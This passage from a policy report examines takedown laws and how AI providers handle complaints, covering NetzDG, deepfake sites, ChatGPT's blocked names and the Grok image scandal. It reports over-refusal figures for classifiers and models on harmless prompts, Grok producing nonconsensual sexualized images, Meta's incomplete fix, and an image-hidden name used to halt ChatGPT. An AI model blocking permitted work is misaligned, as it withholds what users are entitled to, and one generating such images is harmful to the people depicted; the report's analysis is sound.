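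|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.45 to 0.42 | 0.40 to 0.43 | −0.06 |
| Identity attacks | 0.60 to 0.57 | 0.53 to 0.59 | −0.09 |
| Threats | 0.38 to 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.32 | −0.02 |

These raw differences probably exaggerate the effect, because fewer than half of the users tweeted on these topics both before and after the law. When Andres and Slivko compared each user's tweets with that user's earlier ones and accounted for elections and terrorist attacks, the effect shrank to −0.02 for toxicity and −0.03 for identity attacks. They found no clear effect on threats, which were already illegal.

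Andres and Slivko also counted tweets that scored above 0.5. The number fell by 8% to 11%, depending on the measure, although the result for threats could easily be due to chance and three of the others are significant only by a loose standard. Identity attacks fell by about one per user each month, from an average of nine. In a 2023 revision, they put the overall fall in hateful tweets at 11%.

The effect disappeared in a test that set the law's start date a year earlier, as expected if the law was the cause. There was also no effect across the same users' tweets on all subjects. But the change was mostly among tweets with middling scores. The number of extremely hateful tweets barely changed, so the law seems to have made ordinary hostility milder without doing much about the worst posts.

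### Toxic users and attacks on refugees

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compares groups of German-language Twitter users, on the reasoning that the law should most affect people who had already posted hateful material. From 811,332 tweets containing the German word for refugee, it identifies the quarter of users whose tweets before the law were the most toxic. After the law, the toxicity of these users' refugee tweets fell by 19% of the average score, relative to other users. For followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), the fall was 5%.

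The 5% figure is safer for a forecaster to use. Users chosen for their high scores in one period will include some who were unusually angry at the time, and those users' scores will tend to drop later even without a new law. Selecting users by the party they follow largely avoids this problem.

The summary of an October 2023 version by Jiménez Durán and colleagues reports a 4% fall for far-right users, which corresponds to the later 5% figure, not the 19%. The earlier version used 346,167 tweets and already reported a 19% fall for highly toxic users, though it defined them as the top tenth.

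The same researchers also studied 10,080 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between 2016 and 2019, mostly damage to refugees' homes and assaults. They estimated each municipality's exposure to far-right social media from its number of AfD Facebook followers per resident. For each standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) of additional exposure, incidents fell by a further 1% after the law.

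This percentage is approximate because the researchers transformed the counts in a way that gives true percentages only when counts are large, and most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters. The fall is 7% to 8% of the average transformed count before the law.

A general calming after the refugee crisis or the 2017 election does not easily explain the result, because incidents rose slightly in places with more AfD voters, as opposed to more AfD Facebook followers, relative to other places. Surveys showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees, so Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that the law made attacks harder to organize. The effect was twice as large for incidents with several attackers as for those with one, but group attacks were more common to begin with, and the researchers knew the number of attackers in only 9% of cases.

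The municipal comparison measures only differences between places, so it cannot give a national total. To estimate one, the researchers used data from 21 other countries to model Germany without the law. They estimated that Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than it would have had without the law. This figure is less certain because countries record hate crimes very differently.

### What could have produced the fall

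Removals must explain part of the decline. Twitter removed at least 50,000 tweets under the law in 2018, and Andres and Slivko could collect only tweets still online in May 2020. But if removals were the main cause, the most hateful tweets should have declined most, and they did not. Twitter also told other researchers that the law had not increased deletions, because its own rules already covered most of the illegal material. In a 2022 field experiment by Jiménez Durán, which Andres and Slivko describe, Twitter deleted 3.5% of reported hateful tweets and 2.1% of unreported ones. At those rates, about 70 reports produce one extra deletion.

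Andres and Slivko think that users mainly softened their own language for fear of losing a tweet or an account. The field experiment does not support this, since users did not censor themselves after Twitter deleted their tweets. People may still have reacted to news of the law, even if having their own tweets deleted did not change their behavior. Removing toxic tweets could also have prevented others, because toxic tweets tend to provoke more of them.

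Users who left Twitter don't account for much of the fall. About 20% of the German users in the sample stopped tweeting on these subjects after the law, compared with 24% of the comparison group, and the effect remained among those who stayed. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the platforms covered by the law gained about 8% more users in Germany, relative to other websites and other countries. Neither team measured posts on Telegram, which the law did not cover until 2021. If some users posted their worst remarks there instead, the Twitter figures overstate the fall in total hate speech.

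Moderation changes unrelated to the takedown duty are a bigger problem when a study compares toxic users with milder ones than when it compares Germans with Austrians. If Twitter had tightened its rules worldwide in the same months, the change would have affected both Germans and Austrians, so comparing them would remove its effect. Comparing toxic users with milder ones would not remove it, because stricter rules affect toxic users more in every country.

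The timing also leaves some doubt about whether the law caused the decline. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, describe the law's effects as instant, and toxicity did begin to fall in the last quarter of 2017, but the fines applied only from January 2018. Twitter may have prepared early, or the end of the September election campaign may have calmed the debate. The election is a less likely explanation because Andres and Slivko got much the same result in a test that left out the six months before January 2018.

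Given the results of the two studies, the law probably reduced hateful language on Twitter, by roughly 5% to 10% among the users most likely to post it.

### How harm can fall when complaints go nowhere

Harmful content could have fallen even though Facebook hid its NetzDG complaint form, because a company that fears a fine can add moderators or improve its automatic filters, and both also catch posts that nobody has reported. The Counter Extremism Project (2019) observed that Facebook removed vast amounts of material under its own rules, which carried less legal risk than handling the same posts as NetzDG complaints. It doubted that the law had changed much at Google or Twitter, but published this assessment before either causal study.

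The only direct evidence that posts became milder comes from Twitter, where the complaint option was easy to find, although users had to choose the section of the criminal code that a tweet violated. Facebook did not let researchers collect posts from users' profiles. Its contribution to the fall in attacks is also uncertain, because Jiménez Durán and colleagues get almost identical results when they measure exposure by AfD followers on Twitter instead of on Facebook. Nobody has shown whether Facebook reduced hate speech despite its poor complaint channel.

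### Copyright notices against intimate images

Before the Take It Down Act, many victims in the United States used copyright removal requests to get intimate images taken down. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined more than 54,000 of these requests, covering over 85 million web addresses, in *A Law of One's Own*. For a smaller set of recent requests, they checked daily whether each page still loaded and still appeared in Google Search.

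When a request concerned private images rather than a performer's commercial work, more than half of the links disappeared from Google Search within 48 hours. The websites hosting the images removed only 5.4% of links in that time, and the median link stayed up for more than 45 days. Most of the sites that victims reported for private images were small.

The hosts' response times are hard to interpret because the requests, taken from the Lumen archive, are mostly ones that victims sent to Google. Victims often write to the host first and turn to Google only if the host does nothing, so the data would miss hosts that removed an image promptly. Hosts in general may therefore be faster than these figures suggest. But the hosts in the data may be slower than the figures suggest, because the researchers measured from the request to Google and some hosts had received a complaint weeks earlier.

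Even after a successful removal, people often repost the image on the same site or another, according to Li and colleagues, and the victim has to start over. A copyright notice covers only the copies it lists, and the person who posted the image may receive the victim's name and contact details. Victims also can't properly use copyright law for pictures that someone else took, since the photographer normally owns the rights. Many hosts are outside the United States and can ignore the notice.

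### When users move to other sites

When one site closes, its users can move to another. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate activity in each site's deepfake section without the vote and the shutdown, they combined data from the site's other pornographic sections to match the deepfake section's activity before the vote.

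| Site and section | Extra posts a week after the vote | Extra new contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, AI-generated images | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board, 86% asked for a fake sexual image of someone, usually a private individual such as a girlfriend, coworker or classmate. The researchers found no sign that any of the three sites was taking images down.

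The Act's duty to remove images began only in May 2026, so these figures are not evidence that the Act failed. They also cannot be used to separate the effect of the vote from the effect of MrDeepfakes closing. Activity on Website A began to rise in March 2025, around a compliance deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. Better image generators could also have increased AI-made posts relative to other pornography. In this study, the evidence that a new law and the loss of a major site did not reduce activity elsewhere is stronger than the evidence that they increased it.

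*It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines forum discussions in which some users note that the Act makes platforms and people who share images liable, but not people who request the images, teach others to make them or advertise the tools. According to the study, enforcement may also be selective because it depends on the Federal Trade Commission.

### Conditions that separate the results

| | NetzDG and Twitter | Copyright notices to Google Search | Copyright notices to image hosts |
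|---|---|---|---|
| Result | About 10% fewer hateful tweets | Over half of links gone within 48 hours | About 5% of links gone within 48 hours |
| Penalty for inaction | Fine of up to €50 million | Damages, if the victim sues | Damages, if the victim sues |
| Companies responsible | A few large ones | One large one | Many small sites |
| Within reach of the law | Yes | Yes | Often not |

Google and the hosts received complaints about the same pictures under the same law, so the size of the penalty cannot explain the gap between them. Google has assets and staff in the United States, and it loses almost nothing by dropping one link. A small foreign site may have no assets that a US court can seize, and such pictures may be its whole business.

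The evidence that penalties matter comes from an audit by the University of Michigan School of Information, which found that X acted on copyright reports but not on reports under its own policy. Germany's NetzDG carried a large fine and applied to a very concentrated market. Facebook alone had 95% of daily social media users there in 2018, so a regulator could influence most of what people saw by watching a handful of companies.

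One body of research measures how hateful posts are, and the other measures how long pictures stay up. A takedown duty is most likely to reduce harm when the fine is large, a few companies host most of the material, and the law can reach those companies, but the research cannot show how much each condition contributes.

The largest AI providers meet the last two conditions in the countries where they do most of their business, and the EU's fines are large enough to meet the first. Many "nudify" sites are more like the small image hosts. A model that people can download and run on their own computers is even harder to control, because no company handles the requests and a complaint cannot change copies people already have.

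## What an AI provider can change after a complaint

An AI provider that runs a model on its own servers can act on a complaint, but its options differ from a platform's. Some findings about platforms therefore apply more strongly to AI providers, others apply less strongly, and a few may reverse.

### A tendency instead of a stored item

A copyright notice gives a platform the location of a file, which the platform can compare with the original before deleting it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright law and generative AI, points out that a notice to an AI provider concerns future outputs, which may differ from each other and resemble the protected work in different ways, so the provider has to predict what to block.

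Complaints are also harder to check because a model gives varying answers to the same question. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers about a teacher include the false claim that her school dismissed her for theft. A reviewer who asks about her 10 times has a 60% chance of never seeing the claim, and would need to ask 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same variation also makes a fix hard to test. If the claim still appeared in 1% of answers after the fix, a reviewer who asked 59 times would miss it more than half of the time.

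An AI provider is more likely than a platform to leave a valid complaint unaddressed, since a reviewer who can't reproduce the problem may close the complaint in good faith. A mistaken block also does more damage than a wrongly deleted comment, because it affects every later answer on the subject.

The finding about reposted images could reverse for AI providers, because one complaint could prevent thousands of similar outputs if the provider fixes the cause. Victims have to report each new copy of an image to a platform.

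### Answers that only one person sees

Other people can see and report a post on a platform, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, and that user may have wanted it. A low number of complaints is therefore even weaker evidence of low harm for a chatbot than for a platform.

Wrongful blocks are also harder to correct, because a private answer has no author to send a counter-notice. Users notice when a chatbot refuses their requests and may switch to a competitor, so providers have more reason to avoid blocking popular requests than to avoid blocking facts about one person.

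Privacy can also lower the legal risk of ignoring a complaint. In a review for the legal journal Jotwell, John Goldberg considers someone who learns from a friend that a chatbot makes false claims about them but can't find out who else has seen those claims. That person would struggle to prove harm. Someone who lost a job because an employer queried the chatbot and it invented a criminal conviction would have a much stronger case.

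The fall in hateful tweets after Germany's NetzDG is weak evidence of how a similar law would affect AI models' private answers. Twitter users may have softened their language because they feared penalties, and a model has no such fear. Harmful answers become rarer only if the provider changes its system or users ask for them less often.

### Output that the provider made itself

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from defamation claims over what users write. Goldberg agrees with the law professor Eugene Volokh that Section 230 will typically not protect AI companies, because their programs generate the false statements. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes a scholarly consensus that AI providers are not platforms and should not have platforms' defenses.

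Courts have begun to apply this reasoning. A Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, as Google's own words, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Google is contesting the ruling, as MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports. In July 2026 a US court refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over AI output, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That decision lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Google is liable.

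Companies have been found to ignore complaints when no penalty applies, but that could change if courts keep holding providers responsible, because a complaint would itself create legal risk. US public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that a company may be liable if it knows its software regularly produces a particular false statement and does nothing. Knowing only that chatbots sometimes invent things may not be enough to make the company liable.

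This rule could also discourage companies from looking for errors. Henderson and his co-authors warn that a company that corrects false statements by hand creates evidence that it knew about them. A mandatory complaint channel would make it harder for a company to remain unaware of false statements.

### Five responses, from cheapest to most expensive

The table puts the possible responses in rough order of cost. The times are estimates for a large provider.

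| Response | Time needed | How it fails | Lawful use it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the account | Minutes | The user opens another account, and the model still answers everyone else | Everything else the user did with the account |
| Block a name or phrase | Hours to days | The same claim appears in other words or in another product | True statements, and anything about people with the same name |
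| Add or tighten a classifier | Days to weeks | Some harmful outputs get through | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Withdraw a feature | Hours, once managers agree | Users turn to another feature or company | Every lawful use of the feature |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | The output may persist or return | Answers on unrelated subjects may get worse |

Banning accounts works best when a few people cause much of the harm, such as a user who makes hundreds of fake nudes. It doesn't help when someone asks an innocent question about a teacher and gets a false answer. A victim who finds a fake picture on a website usually can't tell the provider which account made it, so the provider needs its own records to trace the user.

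### The names ChatGPT would not produce

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed it. OpenAI agreed in April 2023, within the 28 days Hood had set, to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). By mid-2023, ChatGPT was ending any conversation that included his name.

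In late November 2024, users noticed that the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT show an error message and end the session, whatever the question. They soon found other names with the same effect, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza.

This is over-removal, because the filter stopped true statements along with false ones. ChatGPT could not tell users that Hood had exposed the bribery, which would have cleared him. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not use ChatGPT to sort a class list. Attackers could also exploit the filter. An engineer, Riley Goodside, stopped a session by hiding Mayer's name in faint type inside an image, and a website owner could have put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

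The block also did not apply to OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on the same models, so the false claim about Hood could still appear there.

Only Hood's case has a well-documented cause. Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him, but he had not sued and said OpenAI never contacted him. Scorza had explained online how to use EU privacy law to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted, and Mike Masnick infers in Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* that OpenAI blocked Scorza's name in response. Zittrain had made no demand and did not know why his name was blocked. Mark Walters's name was not blocked, although he had sued OpenAI for defamation. OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer's name, saying one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

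Masnick suggests that blocking a name may be the cheapest way to avoid a nuisance lawsuit, though he doubts the method can last. The earlier model of complaint costs supports his point about cost. A provider loses almost nothing when ChatGPT can't discuss one person out of billions, while reviewing its output about that person takes time and a lawsuit would cost far more.

Meta's response to Robby Starbuck shows how blocking a name in one product can fail to stop false claims in another. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck sues Meta, claiming AI chatbot defamed him* reports that Meta told his lawyer in August 2024 that it had done enough to stop its chatbot making false claims about him and considered the matter closed. His complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), alleges that Meta had only removed his name from written answers, and that a voice feature was repeating and embellishing the claims by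 April 2025. Fortune reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologized that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

### Volokh's proposal to block false claims

In 2023 Volokh proposed blocking the false claim instead of the name. He explains the idea in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* through the case of a man he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot invented quotations and a federal prosecution. It would work as follows:

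1. R.R. tells the company that the quotations do not appear in the publications named and that no record of a prosecution exists.
2. An employee checks this with a quick search of the web and a news database.
3. The company adds the false claims to a table.
4. Software compares each new answer with the table and deletes any match before the user sees it. The model itself stays the same.

If the company did not act fairly promptly after a complaint and its program kept repeating the claims, the company would be acting with knowledge or recklessness, which is enough for actual malice. If it took reasonable steps to block the claims, it would not be liable for knowing defamation, even if the filter sometimes failed. Volokh is inclined not to require the company to investigate when the complainant disputes a credible source that the chatbot reported accurately.

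Volokh compares an AI company to a bookstore, which can become liable for a libelous book once it learns what the book contains. He argues that the company should be at least as responsible, because it made the program and can change it.

He concedes that the filter would block some harmless mentions of R.R. and miss some reworded versions of the claim. He thinks this is tolerable because most people who could damage R.R.'s reputation would simply ask about him without trying to evade the filter. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, which makes it easier to compare the meaning of two statements.

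False complaints are a harder problem. Henderson and his co-authors favor some form of notice-and-takedown for persistent errors, but they warn that people could use unsupported allegations to remove true information about themselves. They cite Volokh's research on people who invented lawsuits and court judgments to get internet companies to remove material. An employee who makes only basic checks might accept a forged judgment.

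Liability could also make providers too cautious. Henderson and his co-authors worry that chatbots might say only positive things about people, or nothing, and so conceal the truth about a sexual predator. Volokh acknowledges a similar danger in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, and adds that small companies may be unable to afford the lawyers and insurance that large ones can. He answers that the law generally makes other industries pay for the harm their products cause. ChatGPT's name blocks suggest the concern is realistic. A company could satisfy Volokh's rule by blocking R.R.'s name entirely, and the rule doesn't penalize blocking too much.

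Masnick would instead hold users responsible if they publish or otherwise act on a chatbot's claim without checking it. This would cover a blogger who repeats an invented crime and an employer who rejects an applicant because of one. But the applicant may never learn why they were rejected, and the provider would have little legal reason to stop the claim from appearing again.

The James Madison Institute (2025), a US think tank, has published a narrower version. The complainant would have to supply the exact prompt and output and show concrete harm, and the provider would not be liable if the user had steered the chatbot toward the claim. These conditions would deter careless complaints and make errors easier to reproduce. They would also exclude many victims who don't have the prompt because someone else typed it.

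### How many lawful outputs a filter blocks

A classifier is software that sorts prompts or outputs into allowed and forbidden. It can cover a whole category of harm, including cases nobody has reported, but even a low error rate matters when harmful outputs are rare.

Suppose a provider's system produces 1 billion outputs a day, 10,000 of them harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would stop 9,000 harmful outputs and miss 1,000. It would also block about 1 million lawful outputs, or roughly 111 for each harmful one it stops.

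| Filter | Harmful outputs stopped | Lawful outputs blocked | Lawful per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 9,000 | About 1 million | 111 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 9,900 | About 10 million | 1,010 |
| The first filter, then a second check of what it flags | 8,550 | About 10,000 | 1.2 |

Replacing the first filter with the stricter one stops 900 more harmful outputs but blocks 9 million more lawful ones, or 10,000 for each extra harmful one stopped. The last row assumes that a slower, more accurate check confirms 95% of the harmful outputs and releases 99% of the lawful ones. This check is practical because it examines only about one output in a thousand. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since both checks would tend to make mistakes on the same borderline cases.

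The first filter is worth using if one harmful output does more than 111 times as much damage as one wrongful block. That is easy to believe for instructions for a biological weapon, but not for a rude joke.

Someone who receives 20 outputs a day would have one wrongly blocked by the first filter every 50 days on average. But these errors mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them. Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier caused about three quarters of the failures.

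*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though these rates come from only 12 prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused once in 180 attempts across the whole set, including the riskier prompts, so how much lawful use a provider blocks depends heavily on its own choices.

Users report similar problems outside the laboratory. Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about them. Users generally found that the tools blocked obviously malicious material well. But fiction writers complained that the tools blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories, and identical requests sometimes got different results. Few of the companies explained how to report a problem or appeal a decision.

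### Withdrawing a feature or retraining the model

Withdrawing a feature is quick and reliable, but it also ends lawful uses. The loss is small if an earlier version can replace the feature, as when OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Otherwise the loss can last for years. A reader commenting on Masnick's article recalls that Google's photo software labeled a picture of Black people as gorillas in 2015, and that Google removed the label and had still not restored it years later.

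Retraining does not guarantee that the output will stop, though it appears to be the most thorough response. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing data from a model's training and suppressing what the model produces. A company could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from its training data and train a new model from scratch, but that model might still produce a recognizable Spiderman from what remains, such as photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colors red and blue might prevent this, but it would ruin the model for many other purposes.

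Further training of an existing model is cheaper and can make a particular output less likely. But the underlying information may remain, and a user's prompt can bring it out again. The change can also affect answers to seemingly unrelated questions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, describes suppressing an output as more pragmatic than thoroughly removing the information, which is hard to scale and guarantee.

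*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* concludes that retraining from scratch after each notice would be "completely unworkable". A provider is more likely to collect complaints and use them when it trains its next model. An auditor who repeats the reported prompts after two months might therefore test too early to detect an improvement.

### Feedback buttons and complaints that need an answer

Most chatbots already collect reactions through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs buttons and 29% (152 people) had sent written comments. Only 11.2% of those who wrote, or about 17 people, reported any follow-up from OpenAI. The sample was mostly young and does not represent all users.

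A thumbs-down can still change a model. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used feedback on inaccurate answers, along with other data, to make GPT-4 invent things less often than its predecessor. Such ratings are useful for common faults that users recognize, but much less useful when the user wanted the harmful answer, because that user may press thumbs-up. People harmed by someone else's request can't rate the answer, since only the person in the conversation has the buttons.

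Under a mandated complaint channel, anyone affected can complain, and the provider must decide each case and tell the complainant what it decided. This leaves a record that an auditor can follow, though the provider may reply without fixing the problem.

ChatGPT users can now report a concern to OpenAI by pressing thumbs-down and choosing "Safety or Legal concern", and anyone can use a separate web form. According to OpenAI's instructions, its staff may add filters or take other measures after a report, but the instructions contain no deadline or promise of a reply.

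## How AI providers have responded to complaints so far

The public evidence on how AI providers handle complaints comes from a few small tests and a few scandals. In one test of a complaint form, OpenAI answered one of 20 reports. In the largest scandal, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualized images of real people on a huge scale in the winter of 2025 to 2026. xAI restricted Grok twice in one week in January 2026, while the press and regulators in several countries were pushing it to act.

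### Twenty reports to OpenAI

In September 2025, researchers at the campaign group CCDH opened a ChatGPT account for "Mimi", an invented 13-year-old in Dublin. They held two conversations on 16 September, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily answer, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. Its answers included fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets.

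The next day the researchers chose the 20 most harmful answers and reported each one separately through OpenAI's form for European users. They then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days. The reply did not identify the report it was answering, address the harmful answers or explain how to take the matter further.

CCDH selected the answers itself and applied its own definition of harm. Because the requests were framed as being for a presentation, a reviewer might reasonably have judged some of the answers educational and rejected those reports. That doesn't explain the lack of a reply, since a company can reject a complaint and still respond to it. But not replying may have been lawful, because the DSA's notice procedure probably doesn't cover private chats, and an answer can be harmful to a child without being illegal.

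A more important limit is that CCDH counted replies, not changes to ChatGPT. The test is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI treats complainants than of whether it fixes its model. A real child who reported an answer about suicide would probably have received no reply, and at best would have waited a week for one.

### How the Grok images spread

Users of X, which xAI owns, can tag Grok in a public post and get a reply in the same thread. In May 2025 a press investigation found that Grok was undressing women in photographs on request and posting the results publicly. According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*, Grok began to refuse these requests after the report came out. The problem returned at the end of the year, when X added a new image-editing tool.

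PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) traces the new trend to edits of famous people, including one that Musk requested of himself. Users soon turned to pictures of private individuals. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. CCDH used software to classify a sample of 20,000 images and counted 12,995 as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of all 4.6 million images would be about 3 million.

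CCDH's estimate includes about 23,000 images that appeared to show children. Australia's online safety regulator found that the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material, although some commentators describe all of the images in CCDH's estimate that appeared to show children that way.

### What came before each restriction

The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) lists most of the official steps. The Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) adds the deadline that the UK regulator Ofcom set for X. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the contact from the UK's data protection regulator, and Kotaku describes the early press reports.

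| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | X launches the image-editing tool |
| 2 January 2026 | India's IT ministry gives X 72 hours to report on what it is doing; around the same day, the Guardian reports that Grok is undressing people |
| About 5 January | Ofcom asks X to explain itself by 9 January |
| 7 January | The UK data protection regulator says it has contacted X and xAI after receiving complaints |
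| 9 January | X limits image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's governor and attorney general demand answers; xAI announces wider restrictions |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court orders X and xAI to stop |

In early January, X responded as a platform would, saying that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). But Grok kept generating sexualized images.

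The subscriber limit took effect on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and Ofcom received xAI's response the same day. By then newspapers had been covering the images for at least a week, and Musk had initially laughed off the trend. The limit let fewer people make such requests and may have made those people easier to trace through their payment details, but paying users could continue.

xAI announced the second restriction two days after Ofcom opened its formal investigation, saying it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By the next day, Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked the chatbot, according to Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026).

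This order of events suggests that regulators had more influence than the press, but press reports probably prompted many of the regulators to act, so we cannot separate the two influences from the dates alone. We can learn more from the January restrictions. X stopped Grok from making sexualized images in public posts everywhere, which dealt with what journalists and the public could see. For other uses, xAI blocked such images only in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", which it did not name. One would expect this from a company trying to limit both embarrassment and legal risk. If its main aim had been to protect the people in the pictures, it would have had no reason to treat private requests differently from one country to another.

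### What Grok still produced

The restrictions had gaps from the start. Taylor Wessing cites reports that on the morning of 15 January, users in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear. Landers, Cuevas and Craig report in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that the separate Grok Imagine app also continued to produce explicit images.

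The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often stating that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. If Grok's behavior had not changed, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement.

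The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. A provider could therefore prevent this kind of output with methods others already use, and xAI's failure to do so was mostly a matter of choice or effort.

For public posts, the best evidence is *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), which sampled conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after both restrictions. Software screened 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image, and one of the researchers checked every case it flagged. In 1,526 of the 50,041 conversations (3.05%), a user explicitly asked for an intimate or sexualized image of a real person and Grok complied. In 57 of these cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

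Such images appeared throughout the five weeks. Their share was a few percent on most days and once rose slightly above 6%. About 81% of the people shown were feminine-presenting. The software classed 23% as private individuals, though it assigned people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

The true share could be higher or lower. The researchers could not retrieve the pictures from another 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those pictures for breaking its rules. One person made the final judgment on what counted as intimate. X had refused the team's request for official data access in late 2025, so they collected the posts through their own accounts.

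The 3% figure is not directly comparable with the January estimates of 41% and 65%, because those covered sexualized images in general, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people. They have no data from before the restrictions and draw no conclusion about the trend. Still, the gap is wide, and the Reuters reporters also noticed that the flood of public images had stopped. The restrictions probably reduced the number of public images a great deal without ending them.

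The 1,526 remaining images in the sample came from 839 users, and the nine most active users made a fifth of them, or about 34 each. Banning an account is the easiest response available to a provider, and X had said in January that it suspended offenders. Banning those nine users early could have prevented up to 310 of the images, unless they had opened new accounts.

### Investigations and a court order

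Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but its powers over the Grok chatbot are limited. In February 2026, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. It could still examine what Grok did on X, and announced that it would test the service with its own accounts and devices. In October it narrowed the investigation to illegal content, but had not yet made any findings.

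Ofcom did get one quick result. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes a separate fault that sometimes let accounts reach pornography on X without passing an age check. X changed its system immediately when Ofcom raised this. Unlike the problem with Grok's image editing, this fault was specific, could be fixed without giving up a popular feature, and had a fix that Ofcom could easily check.

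The European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation was still open in early December, more than ten months later. By then, X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and none of them assessed Grok (Vergnolle, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

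In the Netherlands, Offlimits, an expertise center on online sexual abuse, and a victims' fund thought regulators were moving too slowly, so Offlimits sued X and xAI with the fund's support. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court ordered both companies to stop generating sexualized images of people without their consent in the Netherlands. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, describes this as the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over such content. The court issued the injunction about three months after X launched the tool.

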